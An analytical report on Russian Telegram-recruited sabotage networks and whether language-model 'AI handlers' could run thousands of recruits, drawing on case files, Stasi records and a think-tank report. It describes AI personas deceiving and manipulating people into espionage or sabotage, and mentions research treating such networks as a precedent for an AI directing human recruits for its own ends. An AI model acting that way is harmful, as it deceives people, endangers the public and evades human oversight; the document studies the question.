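# Handler time as a limit on state proxy networks, and what AI handlers would change

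## How remotely run proxy networks work and what handlers do

A proxy network is the chain of intelligence officers, go-betweens and hired hands through which a state acts abroad while distancing itself from the action. In a remotely run network, someone hires strangers over a messaging app, usually Telegram, to photograph a military site, paint a slogan or set a fire, often for a few hundred euros. The press calls these recruits "disposable agents", but a more neutral term is "low-level agents", meaning untrained people who do simple tasks for a foreign intelligence service. Russia is the best-documented employer. The ICCT (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counted 151 known incidents in Russia's sabotage campaign against Europe between February 2022 and February 2026.

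A handler is the person, or in principle the AI system, that gives a recruit tasks, answers questions, checks results and arranges payment. One argument is that handlers' time limits the size of these networks, because a person can hold only so many conversations in a day, and that an AI handler would remove that limit. An AI handler here means a language model that does some or all of this conversational work with thousands of recruits at once. Judging this argument requires knowing which parts of the work handlers do.

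### From embassies to messaging apps

Russian intelligence officers in Europe traditionally worked under diplomatic cover. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled many of them. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), the head of Britain's domestic security service said that Europe had expelled more than 600 Russian officials in 2022 alone, and that MI5 judged over 400 of them to be spies. Two years later he put the total since the invasion at more than 750, "a great majority" of them spies, according to BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns to Vulnerable Recruits as Europe Shuts Down Traditional Spy Networks* wrongly dates the 2022 figure of about 600 to 2024.

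That total is now out of date. Germany alone has expelled more than 80 diplomats, according to official figures in Babel's *Germany has expelled approximately 400 Russians since 2022*. Austria ordered out four more in October 2026 (The Insider, *Austria to expel four Russian diplomats on suspicion of espionage*, 2026), and Cyprus two more by the following month (The Insider, *Cyprus expels two Russian diplomats suspected of espionage*, 2026). Governments have also tried to stop Moscow from sending replacements. Britain refused over 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications between 2018 and late 2022.

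According to Riehle (2024), in *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities*, the result was the dismantling of a large part of Russia's intelligence apparatus in Europe, just when Moscow needed it most. Hiring strangers online filled some of the gap. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, calls this the "gig-economy era" of Russian sabotage, in a report that Fosse 107, a British radio station, summarised from Sky News. Hiring this way was cheaper, but McCallum said that working through proxies had made the Russians less professional and their operations easier to disrupt. More than four years after the invasion, the Kremlin was still trying to rebuild the old apparatus, according to Sahuquillo (2026) in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*.

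Russia was already hiring and directing recruits remotely before the expulsions, which made it rely on the method more. The court files behind The Insider's *Inside Russia's Latvian Sabotage Squad*, a joint investigation with the Baltic outlets Re:Baltica and Delfi, include an arson attempt in Kyiv in January 2022, a month before the invasion, by a young Latvian hired and directed remotely. The man who paid such recruits had been doing so for more than two years when police arrested him in 2023. The Insider adds a second cause, the exposure of officers from Unit 29155, the sabotage squad of Russian military intelligence (the GRU), who could no longer travel in Europe under false names. It credits its own reporting for that exposure, so this explanation should be treated with some caution.

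### The recruitment funnel

The recruitment funnel is the sequence from advertisement to completed task, with people dropping out at every stage. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists who posed as recruits and from court files. The journalists stop before committing a crime, and the files cover only people the police caught, so neither source covers agents who completed a task and got away.

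Advertising takes almost none of a handler's time. Vot Tak, a Russian-language news outlet, counted more than 20 million Telegram posts in the first months of 2026 that offered easy money but hid that the work was sabotage, mainly in Ukraine. LRT published the findings in English as *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026). Intermediary accounts posted the ads for the recruiters, and many of these accounts were deleted within days. On one day in May, about 10,000 near-identical posts named the same contact. GRU-linked units design other campaigns and sympathetic bloggers spread them, according to RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign*. In one hacktivist group of 8,500 members described by the EBU, the European broadcasters' union, a bot posted the tasks.

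Russian services may also seek out recruits. In *Putin's secret terror in Germany*, the Ukrainian cyber expert Kostyiantin Korsun told Urbancik that they use software to profile users of pro-Kremlin channels and then approach the promising ones. Telegram responded that only those who run a channel can identify its subscribers. That doesn't fully answer Korsun's claim, because users who comment publicly identify themselves.

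The handler's work begins when somebody replies. The contact named in those 10,000 posts, who called himself Sasha, told Vot Tak's undercover reporter that he spent 18 hours a day at the computer, received 100 to 150 messages daily and earned $15,000 a month. He was talking to a prospective recruit and had reason to sound busy and well paid. If his figures are accurate, he received a message about every seven minutes on the days with 150. That leaves a fair amount of time for explaining things, dealing with the "workers" and taking the blame when one of them failed, which he also complained about.

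The amount of screening that follows varies by recruiter. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Eyes and Ears”—and Hands* reports that some request an identity document and ask about military experience and appetite for risk. Sasha said in his first message that the work was illegal and offered a price list. A trial task can also screen recruits while taking less of the handler's time. In the undercover exchange that opens *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), by the investigative reporting network OCCRP, the recruiter first asked for a filmed rehearsal in a forest. The recruit spends an afternoon on it, while the handler writes one instruction and watches one video. In other cases the first job is reconnaissance, which tests the recruit and also gives the handler useful information.

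Serious tasks require more work from the handler and the involvement of his superiors, although the recruit still does the travelling and buying and takes the risk. Sasha had to go to his "bosses" to choose targets and set fees, and he returned with requests that the reporter had not prompted. One was for proof that Ukrainian drones were taking off from Lithuania. Four days later, Russia's foreign intelligence service publicly accused Ukraine of planning such launches from the Baltic states. For the Kyiv arson, the handlers supplied written instructions and a plane ticket.

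Recruits here also drop out after the network has spent money on them. The Latvian paymaster testified that he often found someone, bought the tickets and paid an advance, and then the person vanished. One man agreed to an arson but never left home. The recruit who did reach Kyiv lost his nerve and scorched only an outside wall. Normunds Mežviets, who heads Latvia's State Security Service, told The Insider that even people with criminal backgrounds do not easily throw a firebomb into a house.

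Proving that a task is complete is simpler. The agent sends a photo or video of the result, and the handler looks at it. Sasha's network promised payment within an hour of a verified video. Payments range from a few euros for graffiti to substantial amounts for attempted attacks on critical infrastructure, according to a study by the think tank GLOBSEC and the ICCT, summarised in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025). Payment usually starts as cryptocurrency, and someone near the recruit may have to convert it into spendable money, which is a separate job.

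After paying an agent, the handler either uses him again or loses him to arrest or second thoughts and has to start over with a stranger. Reusing an agent saves the time needed for advertising, a first conversation and vetting, which the argument about AI handlers assumes is scarce. Reuse is common. *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) found that more than a third of the 145 agents in its dataset took part in several operations.

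### Officer, intermediary and agent

An intermediary who recruits, pays or passes on tasks usually sits between the intelligence officer and the low-level agent. Schuurman found that the networks are hierarchical and compartmentalised, with officers working through handlers and intermediaries so that Moscow can deny involvement, though careless security sometimes exposes a direct link. UNITED24 Media, citing officials interviewed by the Financial Times, reports that Russian services try to place at least two intermediaries between handler and recruit. "Handler" here means the officer at the top. The press often uses the word this way, which causes some confusion because the person who messages the recruit may be two steps further down.

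The Latvian files show such a chain in unusual detail. Its lowest members were Sergejs Hodonovičs, aged 21 when police arrested him, and Ivan Tarabanov, the youth who had gone to Kyiv. In April 2022 the two travelled to Tallinn and sprayed a hacker group's slogan along the wall around NATO's cyber defence centre. A month later Hodonovičs photographed the Lielvārde military airfield in Latvia. A money launderer named Gļeb had found Hodonovičs in a Telegram chat where he was looking for marijuana, and earned 100 euros for introducing him to the Tallinn job.

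They reported to Martins Griķis, who was 20 when he was arrested and used the name MOT. He spotted and vetted recruits, kept recordings of his "job interviews", and converted cryptocurrency into euros through bank accounts that former classmates had lent him. He took instructions from an anonymous Telegram user called "Alexander", who had demanded a copy of his passport and a short CV before giving him any work. Alexander sent 2,000 euros for the Tallinn job. Hodonovičs received 400 of it, and the rest covered Tarabanov's fee, travel, paint and Griķis's cut. For the airfield, Hodonovičs again got 400 euros and Griķis took 200.

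The operation failed because Hodonovičs dropped a handwritten copy of his instructions outside a house near the airfield. He had made the copy because Telegram was automatically deleting the messages. On appeal, a court sentenced Griķis to three years in prison and Hodonovičs to two years and eight months.

Nobody has established who Alexander was. UNITED24 Media calls him a Russian handler, but the available evidence doesn't establish that. The case files contain no document tying him to the GRU, and the link is based on information from Latvia's security services. Alexander told Griķis that he was a 25-year-old chef from Dnipro, in Ukraine, and he tended to call when drunk. A source familiar with the case suggested to The Insider that he was another recruit rather than an officer, and possibly didn't know whom he was working for.

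By the definition above, Alexander and Griķis split the handler's job. Alexander chose the tasks and supplied the money and some of the contacts, while Griķis did most of the finding, vetting and paying, and dealt with the no-shows. Griķis made about 10,000 euros from it in more than two years, or roughly 400 a month. That looks like a side income from work that took far less time than Sasha's 18-hour days, which suggests that the Latvian end of this chain was not short of handler time. This is only one chain, however, and the total sums that passed through it are unknown.

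Intermediaries already let an officer direct more people than he has time to talk to himself, but this means commissions and less control over who gets hired. Russian Life (2026) reported on a second Baltic network, described by the investigative group Dossier, in which many Telegram followers allegedly sent their observations to one man, Vasilyev, who forwarded material to his own handler. That handler needed to keep up only one conversation, however many informants Vasilyev gathered.

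Not all recruits are hired anonymously. The 2024 plot to send incendiary parcels through the courier firm DHL was among the gravest of the campaign. Its Latvian branch recruited people through old acquaintances from the Soviet army, according to Re:Baltica's *Russian Saboteurs Sent Exploding DHL Packages in Europe via Riga*.

### Two kinds of handling

This is very different from the handling that most people know from spy fiction, which intelligence services still practise. A case officer is a professional who recruits and runs secret sources, traditionally in person. The source has access to valuable information, the relationship lasts years, and the officer spends much of the time on trust, training and the source's state of mind. German investigators, for example, allege that a woman they detained in January 2026 had been passing information about the war to a Russian embassy employee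 since November 2023. Hodonovičs, by contrast, was used only for one evening in Tallinn and one weekend near an airfield.

So an estimate of how many people one handler can run is of little use unless it specifies the kind of handling. A limit based on a case officer's work would badly understate how many people a recruiter can handle by sending each stranger a few dozen messages, and the recruiter's figures can't show how many valuable sources a human or machine could cultivate.

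The two are harder to separate than the phrase "disposable agent" implies. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, argues that Soviet services always hired untrained people for small jobs in the hope that some would become productive agents, and that Russia does the same today. He says remote control is old too, with Telegram now used in place of the particular model of radio that Cold War agents bought. His best example is Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home. Shii first reported by radio, was later handled by an officer who met him in person, and did serious damage as a linguist for American army counterintelligence. The piece is an opinion article and its examples lean towards agents who succeeded, though Riehle concedes that some failed or disappeared.

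The Russian security analyst Andrei Soldatov disagrees. According to Kyiv Post, he argues that Moscow treats its recruits as expendable, and that even an exposed informant can serve it by spreading suspicion among Russian exiles. But in the case described in the same article, officers of Russia's domestic security service pressed a 21-year-old student into informing on exiles, then kept up contact for more than two years, mixing holiday greetings with threats. Even a coerced, expendable agent can take up a lot of a handler's time.

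### What is in dispute

A binding constraint is the stage of a process whose capacity sets total output, so enlarging any other stage adds nothing. Suppose a town has twenty driving instructors and one examiner, who can hold eight tests a day. The examiner is the binding constraint, because hiring more instructors or advertising lessons lengthens the queue without producing more licences. The town's output is best measured by licences issued, with car and lorry licences counted separately, rather than by the number of people who enquire about lessons. The equivalent measure for a proxy network is its operational capacity, the number of tasks of a given seriousness that it completes in a given time.

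Three questions remain open. The first is whether handler time is the binding constraint. Christopher Nehring, who directs the Cyber Intelligence Institute, assumes that it matters when he proposes, in Urbancik's article, that Western services plant a hundred AI-generated fake recruits to keep handlers busy. But if networks are instead short of people willing to commit arson, or of approved targets, wasting handlers' time would achieve much less. The second question, which is disputed, is whether AI handlers would raise operational capacity or only the number of conversations. The third is whether hiring far more strangers would expose a network, since it gives investigators far more chances to find one of them. That depends partly on linkage, the degree to which one discovered agent leads to others through a shared handler, account or payment route, and partly on whether investigators could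 keep up.

Researchers also study these networks as a precedent for an AI system that directs human recruits for its own purposes, with no state behind it.

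## The view that handler time is the limit and AI would remove it

On this view, handler time is what limits how many recruits a service can run. Each recruit takes attention, and a handler has only so much of it each week. The service can't easily hire more handlers, because trained people who speak the recruit's language well are scarce. An AI handler would remove both limits, since one system can hold as many conversations as its computers can support and can write fluently in many languages.

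The fullest statement of this view is *The Digital Case Officer*, a September 2025 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. SCSP wrote it for US intelligence leaders and policymakers, and looked one to three years ahead. From early 2025 it held workshops with experts from the intelligence agencies, former practitioners, lawyers and people from AI companies, then added its own research, using only unclassified sources. The report gives informed opinion about what an AI handler could do, but it isn't based on a trial of a working one.

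SCSP claims that no single human officer could develop dozens of prospects at the same time, but that an AI could pursue "dozens or hundreds" of potential recruitments in parallel, "a breadth limited only by computing resources". SCSP also says an AI could keep up small talk with a prospect for months, recall earlier exchanges word for word, and play several characters at once without mixing up their stories.

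Most of the work it describes consists of reading and writing, which makes the claim plausible:

- **Targeting:** the software searches public and commercial data for people with access to valuable information, and ranks them.
- **Assessment:** it builds a psychological profile of each candidate from what he has left online.
- **Development and recruitment:** an invented persona makes contact, keeps the conversation going and eventually makes the pitch.
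- **Handling:** the system gives the recruit security advice, watches for signs of stress and adjusts his pay to his output.
- **Collection:** it checks his reports against what headquarters already knows and suggests better questions.

The evidence for scale is thinner. SCSP notes that criminals already use chatbots to approach victims, and cites a McAfee survey in which more than one in three people knew someone who had been approached in an online scam by a chatbot posing as a person. This is evidence that machines can start many conversations, but keeping someone cooperative for months, or getting him to do something dangerous, is much harder.

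SCSP is also writing about espionage, which it defines as the secret collection of non-public information from human sources. Applying its argument to networks that hire strangers to set fires extends it beyond that definition. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, also sets covert action aside in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), though he calls AI's ramifications for it "profound".

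The argument may be stronger for sabotage networks than for espionage, because a stranger who photographs an airfield for 400 euros needs far less persuading than an official asked to betray his government. In a footnote, Mulligan imagines a counterintelligence service using an AI to offer people nearby a small fee for jobs such as taking a photo or inspecting a piece of rubbish. A hostile service could use the same arrangement without building a relationship with the people it hires.

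Some evidence also supports the point about language. SCSP quotes an official at Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center as saying that China's operatives have less overseas experience than Russia's and use AI tools to compensate. According to Citizen Portal's summary of his remarks, an FBI assistant director said intelligence officers can use AI to automate recruiting conversations and remove the linguistic cues that used to give them away. For Russia, help with language would matter less in Latvia or Ukraine, where many potential recruits speak Russian, than in Germany or Britain.

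### The arithmetic

The argument reduces to a formula:

recruits = handlers × hours per week ÷ hours per recruit per week

Twenty handlers who each work 40 hours a week have 800 hours between them. If each recruit takes two hours a week, they can run 400 people. The two-hour figure is an assumption. The same team could run 1,600 people at half an hour each, but only 80 at ten hours each, which a frightened or valuable source might well need.

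The handlers' 800 hours also have to cover people who never deliver anything, like the Latvian paymaster's no-shows. If half the time goes to them, only 200 of the 400 people are useful.

Suppose software does the handling instead. A copy of a language model doesn't sleep, so it has 168 hours a week, enough for 84 recruits at two hours each. Five copies could run more people than the 20 human handlers, and a thousand copies could run 84,000. The true figure would be higher still, because a person spends much of those two hours reading and typing, which a model does far faster. With handler time this plentiful, the size of the network would depend on something outside the formula, such as the number of people willing to commit arson.

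AI handlers may help a network as much by reducing the handler time lost to failed conversations as by increasing the number of conversations. A human handler has to drop an unpromising prospect to make time for a better one, but a machine can keep talking to both. A network could then keep thousands of conversations going even if only one in a thousand ever led to a completed task.

However, the formula counts people, not the completed tasks that make up operational capacity. If 400 recruits each complete one task every ten weeks, the network completes 40 a week. With 4,000 recruits, it would complete 400 a week only if the new recruits were as productive as the old ones. They would probably be less productive, because handlers who are short of time have a reason to pick the best candidates first.

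### What past handlers managed

The archive of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the best place to check the two-hour assumption because the Stasi documented its own work in great detail. By 1989 it had about 189,000 informers, or one for about every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. Researchers at the BStU, the agency that formerly kept the files, re-examined the count and explained that it is based mainly on the Stasi's own statistics for 31 December 1988.

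The Stasi also had more than 91,000 full-time staff, by BStU's figures. That is about two informers per employee, but the ratio is nearly useless as a measure of handling because so many of the staff did other work, such as opening letters and listening to phone calls.

Main Department I, the part of the Stasi that watched the army, gives a better ratio. According to Stasi Mediathek, the archive's online collection, it had 2,223 posts in 1989, half of them for officers who ran informers, and 22,585 informers in 1987. That is about 20 informers per handling officer, though the figure is approximate because the dates differ and some posts may have been vacant. An officer with 20 informers and a 40-hour week could give each one at most two hours a week, and less in practice because he had other duties.

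The most detailed record covers one person. Amm, Graessler and Schwarz (1972), in a dissertation for the Stasi's own college, studied "lead informers", who ran other informers on an officer's behalf. One of them worked full time in the agriculture section of a district office and was responsible for 27 people across almost the whole district. This lead informer held about 35 meetings a month, which took roughly 125 hours including travel and produced about 40 usable pieces of information. That is just over one hour per informer per week. At that rate, the 20 handlers in the example could run about 750 people instead of 400.

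The Stasi wanted lead informers for the same reason that SCSP wants digital case officers. Amm and colleagues begin their section on opening up "reserves of time and strength" with the minister, Erich Mielke, presenting lead informers as a relief for the officers. They even expected the officers to have a more harmonious family life, because there would be fewer evening meetings.

This delegation was much like what an AI handler would offer, except that a person did the talking. According to Amm and colleagues, the officer still spent about 40 hours a month on this one lead informer, on preparing, holding and evaluating their working sessions and on meetings to check up on the work. If he would have needed the same 125 hours to run the 27 people himself, delegation cut his time by about two-thirds and let him cover roughly three times as many informers. In the formula, his share comes to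 about 20 minutes per informer per week, so 20 such officers could oversee some 2,300 people, which is a big increase but still a limit.

An AI handler might need less supervision than the lead informer did, because an officer can read its logs without travelling, and travel took up part of the 40 hours. But it might need more if the service trusts it less than a person it has known for years.

Amm and colleagues were arguing for lead informers, and they drew on surveys of officers and of lead informers who were already successful, so their study is not neutral evidence. Even so, they found that using lead informers did not always noticeably improve the quality of the information or of the resulting cases. When asked why their informers performed badly, about half of the lead informers blamed weak skills and about 70 per cent blamed weak commitment to the Stasi, neither of which is obviously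 a shortage of handler time. Amm and colleagues also warned that managers who ignored quality risked treating the use of lead informers as an end in itself.

These ratios are hard to apply to Telegram networks. Stasi officers met their informers in person, so a remote handler, who spends no time travelling, should manage more people. But Stasi informers cooperated for six to ten years or longer on average, mostly out of conviction, according to Stasi Mediathek. Many online recruits disappear after a job or two, and replacing them takes time. No record shows whether remote handlers save more time on travel than they lose to replacing recruits.

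The ratio of 20 informers to one officer also reflects only how many informers officers handled, and they may have been able to handle more. They may have had no time for a 21st informer, or they may not have found another worth having. The figures do support the more modest claim that one person who meets sources individually handles a few dozen at most. That is useful evidence for the view that handler time matters, but it leaves open whether time was the binding constraint.

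### If people keep the key decisions

SCSP would keep people in the process. It wants a human officer to make the final choice of whom to target and the formal decision to recruit, and to approve high-risk tasks and anything that carries serious legal, diplomatic or moral risk. A senior officer and a second official, responsible for counterintelligence, would both have to approve each recruitment. SCSP points out that this is close to existing practice, since junior case officers already need approval from their seniors before they launch an operation.

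It also argues that persuading someone to betray their country depends on trust that "an algorithm cannot" build. That is hard to reconcile with other parts of the report, in which an AI keeps chatting until it has established trust and comes across as an understanding friend. The more ambitious passages describe what might be possible if technology were the only limit. This explains why the two accounts differ, but it doesn't show which is right.

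Mulligan takes a position in between. He says that AI models already rival people at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings", but expects the case officer's work to remain recognisable. A seven-day conversation experiment, described in the section on whether AI can do a handler's work, tests the question more directly. Deep trust matters little for a recruit who sprays a wall for cash. He needs to believe that the money will arrive, and the handler needs to see video of the work.

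SCSP says that a single case officer could oversee "dozens" of AI-driven efforts at once, fewer than the hundreds it allowed for when it discussed computing resources. If dozens means 36, 20 officers could oversee 720 prospects, less than double the 400 in the example. This comparison is a little unfair, because SCSP's officers would be cultivating foreign officials, each of whom would normally take far more than two hours a week. The gain over an unaided officer could therefore be much larger. Even so, computing power would plainly not be the system's only limit.

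How much of the cap remains depends on what humans still have to do. Suppose AI handlers run 2,000 recruits, each recruit gets one task a month, and a human must approve every task. If approval takes 20 minutes, the network needs about 670 hours of human time a month, or roughly four full-time staff. If each task needs five hours of planning and review, as a serious attack easily might, the network needs 10,000 hours, or more than 60 people. Human approval would therefore do very little to limit graffiti, but it would still limit arson or parcel bombs considerably.

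SCSP's rules would require a human controller to approve most of a sabotage network's tasks, because SCSP gives physical activity as an example of a task that needs approval, and nearly everything a low-level agent does is physical activity. SCSP also recommends a control panel that alerts officers when something needs their approval and makes it easy for them to intervene. Approving a task with a quick click would take almost no time, so it would barely limit the number of recruits, but an officer who approves tasks that way is not exercising much judgement.

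Handler time would remain much more of a limit if people still held the conversations, at least with promising recruits. SCSP's report opens with a fictional story, written by a language model, about an officer in 2028 and a system called MARA. MARA picks out a researcher in a foreign ministry and, with the officer's permission, chats with him online for a week. When the researcher offers a secure way to keep talking, the officer takes over and arranges to meet him.

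In that arrangement, the AI saves only the time that officers would otherwise spend on people who never become good sources. If that is nine-tenths of their time, they can run ten times as many good sources, and if it is half, twice as many. Mulligan suggests an "AI officer" for first contact with walk-ins, people who turn up unannounced and offer secrets, which would save time in the same way. He says most walk-ins are useless or dangerous, and the AI would help officers decide whom to meet.

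### Whether a less scrupulous service would keep them

SCSP says rival services "have no constraints around data exploitation", which suggests they would also drop the human checks. American agencies would keep those checks partly for legal and ethical reasons that may not matter much in Moscow. But any service also has selfish reasons to keep people in charge of important decisions. If a machine picks the wrong target, the state can end up responsible for an attack it didn't want, or lose a plan that took months to prepare.

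The Stasi limited what lead informers could do alone. According to Amm and colleagues, its officers took over the material themselves once a case reached a certain stage, for reasons that included security and secrecy. Amm and colleagues also told officers to work out where a lead informer's freedom to give others tasks should end, and how to explain those limits. They wrote that supervising lead informers required able officers and the necessary time.

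Today's networks delegate some decisions and not others. Sasha had to refer targets and fees to his bosses. In the Latvian chain, "Alexander" left most of the hiring to Griķis, so whoever stood behind Alexander was evidently willing to give up control over who got hired. A service like that has little reason to require a human to approve each recruit, and would be more likely to keep control of targets.

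Control of targets does not have to limit the number of recruits, though. An officer can decide once that slogans on public buildings in a certain city are acceptable, and that decision can cover hundreds of recruits. He can't plan an attack on a particular railway line in the same way. So if AI handlers raise the limit, they are likely to raise it first and most for minor jobs.

Russia's eagerness to try is less clear. SCSP's survey of rival services describes Russian operatives as cautious users of AI who rely on their experience with human sources and give the technology a supporting role. Citing Western media reports, it says Russian propagandists had largely given up extensive use of generative AI by 2024 because the results were poor or easy to expose. China and Iran appear keener. SCSP's closest example of AI doing a handler's work comes from Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group that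 used language models to research foreign think tanks and write deceptive emails to people who study North Korea. Even in that case, SCSP describes human officers refining the approach and dealing with the target themselves.

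## The view that other stages are the limit

Someone who holds this view can accept that an AI handler could run thousands of conversations at once and still expect few extra attacks, because any other stage of the work could be the limit. A recruit must be willing and able to do the job, and he needs materials and a target worth attacking. A superior may have to approve the plan, and afterwards someone has to check the result and pay him.

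### A worked example

Suppose a network's handlers can hold 400 conversations a week, its officers can approve 30 tasks, and its paymasters can verify and pay for 50. Suppose also, for now, that every conversation could lead to a task. The network then completes only 30 tasks a week, because its officers can't approve more.

If AI multiplies the number of handlers by ten, the network can hold 4,000 conversations but still completes only 30 tasks, because officers insist on approving each one. If the officers then drop that requirement, output rises to 50 tasks, the most the paymasters can handle.

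| Invented scenario | Conversations | Approvals | Verified payments | Completed tasks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human handlers | 400 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Ten times the handlers | 4,000 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Ten times the handlers, no approval needed | 4,000 | No limit | 50 | 50 |

The handler-time formula gives only the first column of figures. The example favours the rival view because it treats every conversation as a ready recruit. If one conversation in ten produces someone who will finish a task, the handlers supply 40 such people a week, still more than the 30 the officers can use. If only one in fifty does, they supply eight, and handler time is the limit. Ten times as many conversations would then supply 80 people, and output would rise from eight tasks a week to 30. In this example, handler time is the limit whenever the success rate is below 7.5 per cent, or 30 out of 400.

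That holds only if the extra conversations are as productive as the first 400. If the first 400 already include everyone who is willing to set a fire, the next 3,600 add nobody, and the network still completes eight tasks. A shortage of willing recruits can look much like a shortage of handler time, since in both cases each handler gets few tasks completed in a week. The difference is whether recruits are waiting for a handler to reply or handlers are waiting for recruits.

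### People who can finish a job

Indrek Kannik, who directs the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, described the mass recruitment of saboteurs on social media as "trash fishing". He told OCCRP in 2024 that it had a low success rate, "but the resource costs are also minimal". He gave no figures for the success rate or the costs.

Both sides can use this remark. A low success rate means there are many wasted conversations that AI could take over. But if those conversations already take handlers very little time, reducing it further would not change much.

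The phrase came up again in October 2025, at the sentencing of Dylan Earl, who had organised an arson attack in London for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. His barrister said the Russians had been "trash fishing" with a chatbot called Privet Bot, according to a Sky News story carried by Three FM. He was trying to present Earl as an easy target, which the judge rejected. "Chatbot" was also misleading, because OCCRP's undercover reporter had written to the same account and selected his language and country from menus, after which a real person appeared to take over.

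Earl's case shows how few people a handler may need to talk to, because once Earl was recruited, he and his contacts found the others. According to the sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), Earl was in contact with Privet Bot and a second Wagner account. He offered the job to a contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, Nii Kojo Mensah. Mensah brought two more men, and one of them found a driver, whom the jury later acquitted of knowing involvement. In March 2024 the group drove to a warehouse that handled aid for Ukraine and started a fire that did about £1.3 million of damage.

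After the fire, Earl seems to have found paid jobs more easily than people capable of doing them. He told an online contact the next day that "they" had a warehouse in the Czech Republic to burn for 35,000, but doubted that the contact knew anyone who could do it. The next London targets were a Russian dissident's businesses in Mayfair. Earl and Reeves discussed fees of £20,000 to £30,000 with possible attackers, and Earl asked one of them, a customer of his drug business, for an introduction to organised criminals. That man later told police he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad cocaine. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, so nobody knows whom he would have found with more time.

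Officials disagree about how scarce recruits are. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that Russia had turned to criminals out of desperation, and that these criminals were neither reliable nor particularly professional. According to CNN, Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, compared stopping the campaign to whack-a-mole because Russia easily replaces each person caught with several others from Telegram. Both could be right if Russia can easily find people to paint a wall but struggles to find people who can burn down a guarded building and get away. In that case AI handlers would find many more people for minor vandalism, but the number of serious attacks would depend on how many capable recruits Russia could find.

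### Targets and materials

For minor jobs, targets are practically unlimited, since every town has walls and monuments. Privet Bot left recruits to find their own targets. When OCCRP's reporter asked for the address of a fuel depot, the recruiter told him to suggest targets himself.

Valuable targets are harder to find because someone has to know why they matter. The London warehouse looked like any other unit on an industrial estate, but its occupants regularly shipped goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. In Mayfair, Earl had someone film the premises, and the judge noted how carefully this person tried to capture the layout and surroundings. Each such target takes research and a visit, and few warehouses send satellite equipment to Ukraine.

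A successful attack can also make the next one harder. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the London defence think tank RUSI that draws on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, reports that cargo companies and aviation authorities tightened their procedures after incendiary parcels went off at DHL sites in 2024. It also reports that Poland sent thousands of soldiers to protect infrastructure after an explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway in November 2025. A network that attacks more often could therefore make good targets scarcer, whatever its handlers can do.

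Materials probably don't limit crude attacks. The London arsonists bought petrol on the way. The parcel plot, by contrast, needed working devices and people to move them across borders. RUSI reports that a joint team investigated 15 people in connection with it, though the plot may have needed fewer. Sophisticated attacks therefore seem to need much more physical work, which an AI handler can coordinate but can't do.

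### Official approval

Approval can limit a network in two ways. Officers may not have enough hours to review every proposal, or the leadership may not want attacks beyond a certain number or level of risk. Software might help with a shortage of hours, but it can't do much about a leadership that doesn't want more attacks. In that case, the network could be operating below the capacity of every stage.

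The London case contains some evidence that approval matters. The Wagner accounts criticised the clumsy way the men had started the fire, and Privet Bot told Earl to get proper approval for the next one and to give the time and place in advance. This suggests that the recruiter had controlled the first fire more loosely and became stricter after a poor result. A block of offices with flats above stood five metres from the warehouse wall. Nobody was hurt, but deaths there could have caused a far bigger diplomatic crisis than Moscow wanted.

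It is less clear how far up approval has to go. *War Without End*, by CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European security, describes a chain that runs from the Kremlin through the Security Council and the presidential administration to the heads of the intelligence services, and from them to proxies. That describes who directs the campaign as a whole. It doesn't mean that anyone in the Kremlin has to approve a fire in an industrial estate, and no case file shows that happening.

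A political limit is plausible too. Recorded Future's *Preparing for Russia’s New Generation Warfare in Europe* (2026) says that Russia's campaign is opportunistic and "not reflective of Russia's full capabilities". If so, Moscow could carry out more attacks without adding handlers. But Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in warning that worse may come.

Incident numbers could help test this, since a sudden fall without a matching wave of arrests would suggest a decision to hold back. Odessa Journal's *European intelligence agencies are preparing for an escalation of Russian hybrid attacks*, which relays a France24 report, says that reported incidents did fall in 2025 and that experts are unsure whether this was a tactical pause by the Kremlin or a larger change of strategy. The fall may also be partly due to how incidents are counted. The Moscow Times'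 *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) notes that the ICCT often adds incidents to its tally after a long delay, because it waits until it can confidently attribute them to Moscow, so the most recent period tends to look quieter than it was.

### Payment

A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI's workshop that financial gain was the main motive in about 95 per cent of recruitment cases in Poland. But the sums are trivial for a state, so if payment limits the number of tasks, it is because the state has too few ways to get the money to recruits.

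RUSI identifies the conversion of cryptocurrency into cash as the most important and most vulnerable point in the chain. It gives the example of Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager whom a recruiter paid about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. Pavan was staying in Denmark and had to travel to Poland to turn the Bitcoin into cash. A network that pays one teenager can tolerate this inconvenience, but one paying thousands of people a month would depend on thousands of such conversions, many by people who have never used cryptocurrency.

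In another case RUSI describes, three saboteurs working for the GRU each received around $1,000 from the same broker's digital wallet. Sharing a broker makes payment easier to organise, but it also makes the recruits easier to link to one another.

However, many networks avoid the difficulty of paying recruits by withholding the money. RUSI's participants said that recruits often don't receive the promised sums. Recruiters promised 10,000 euros to the 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024, but gave him a used car. In the London case, Wagner apparently refused to pay the full fee, and Mensah and Reeves spent weeks chasing Earl for their money, but both were still willing to consider more work.

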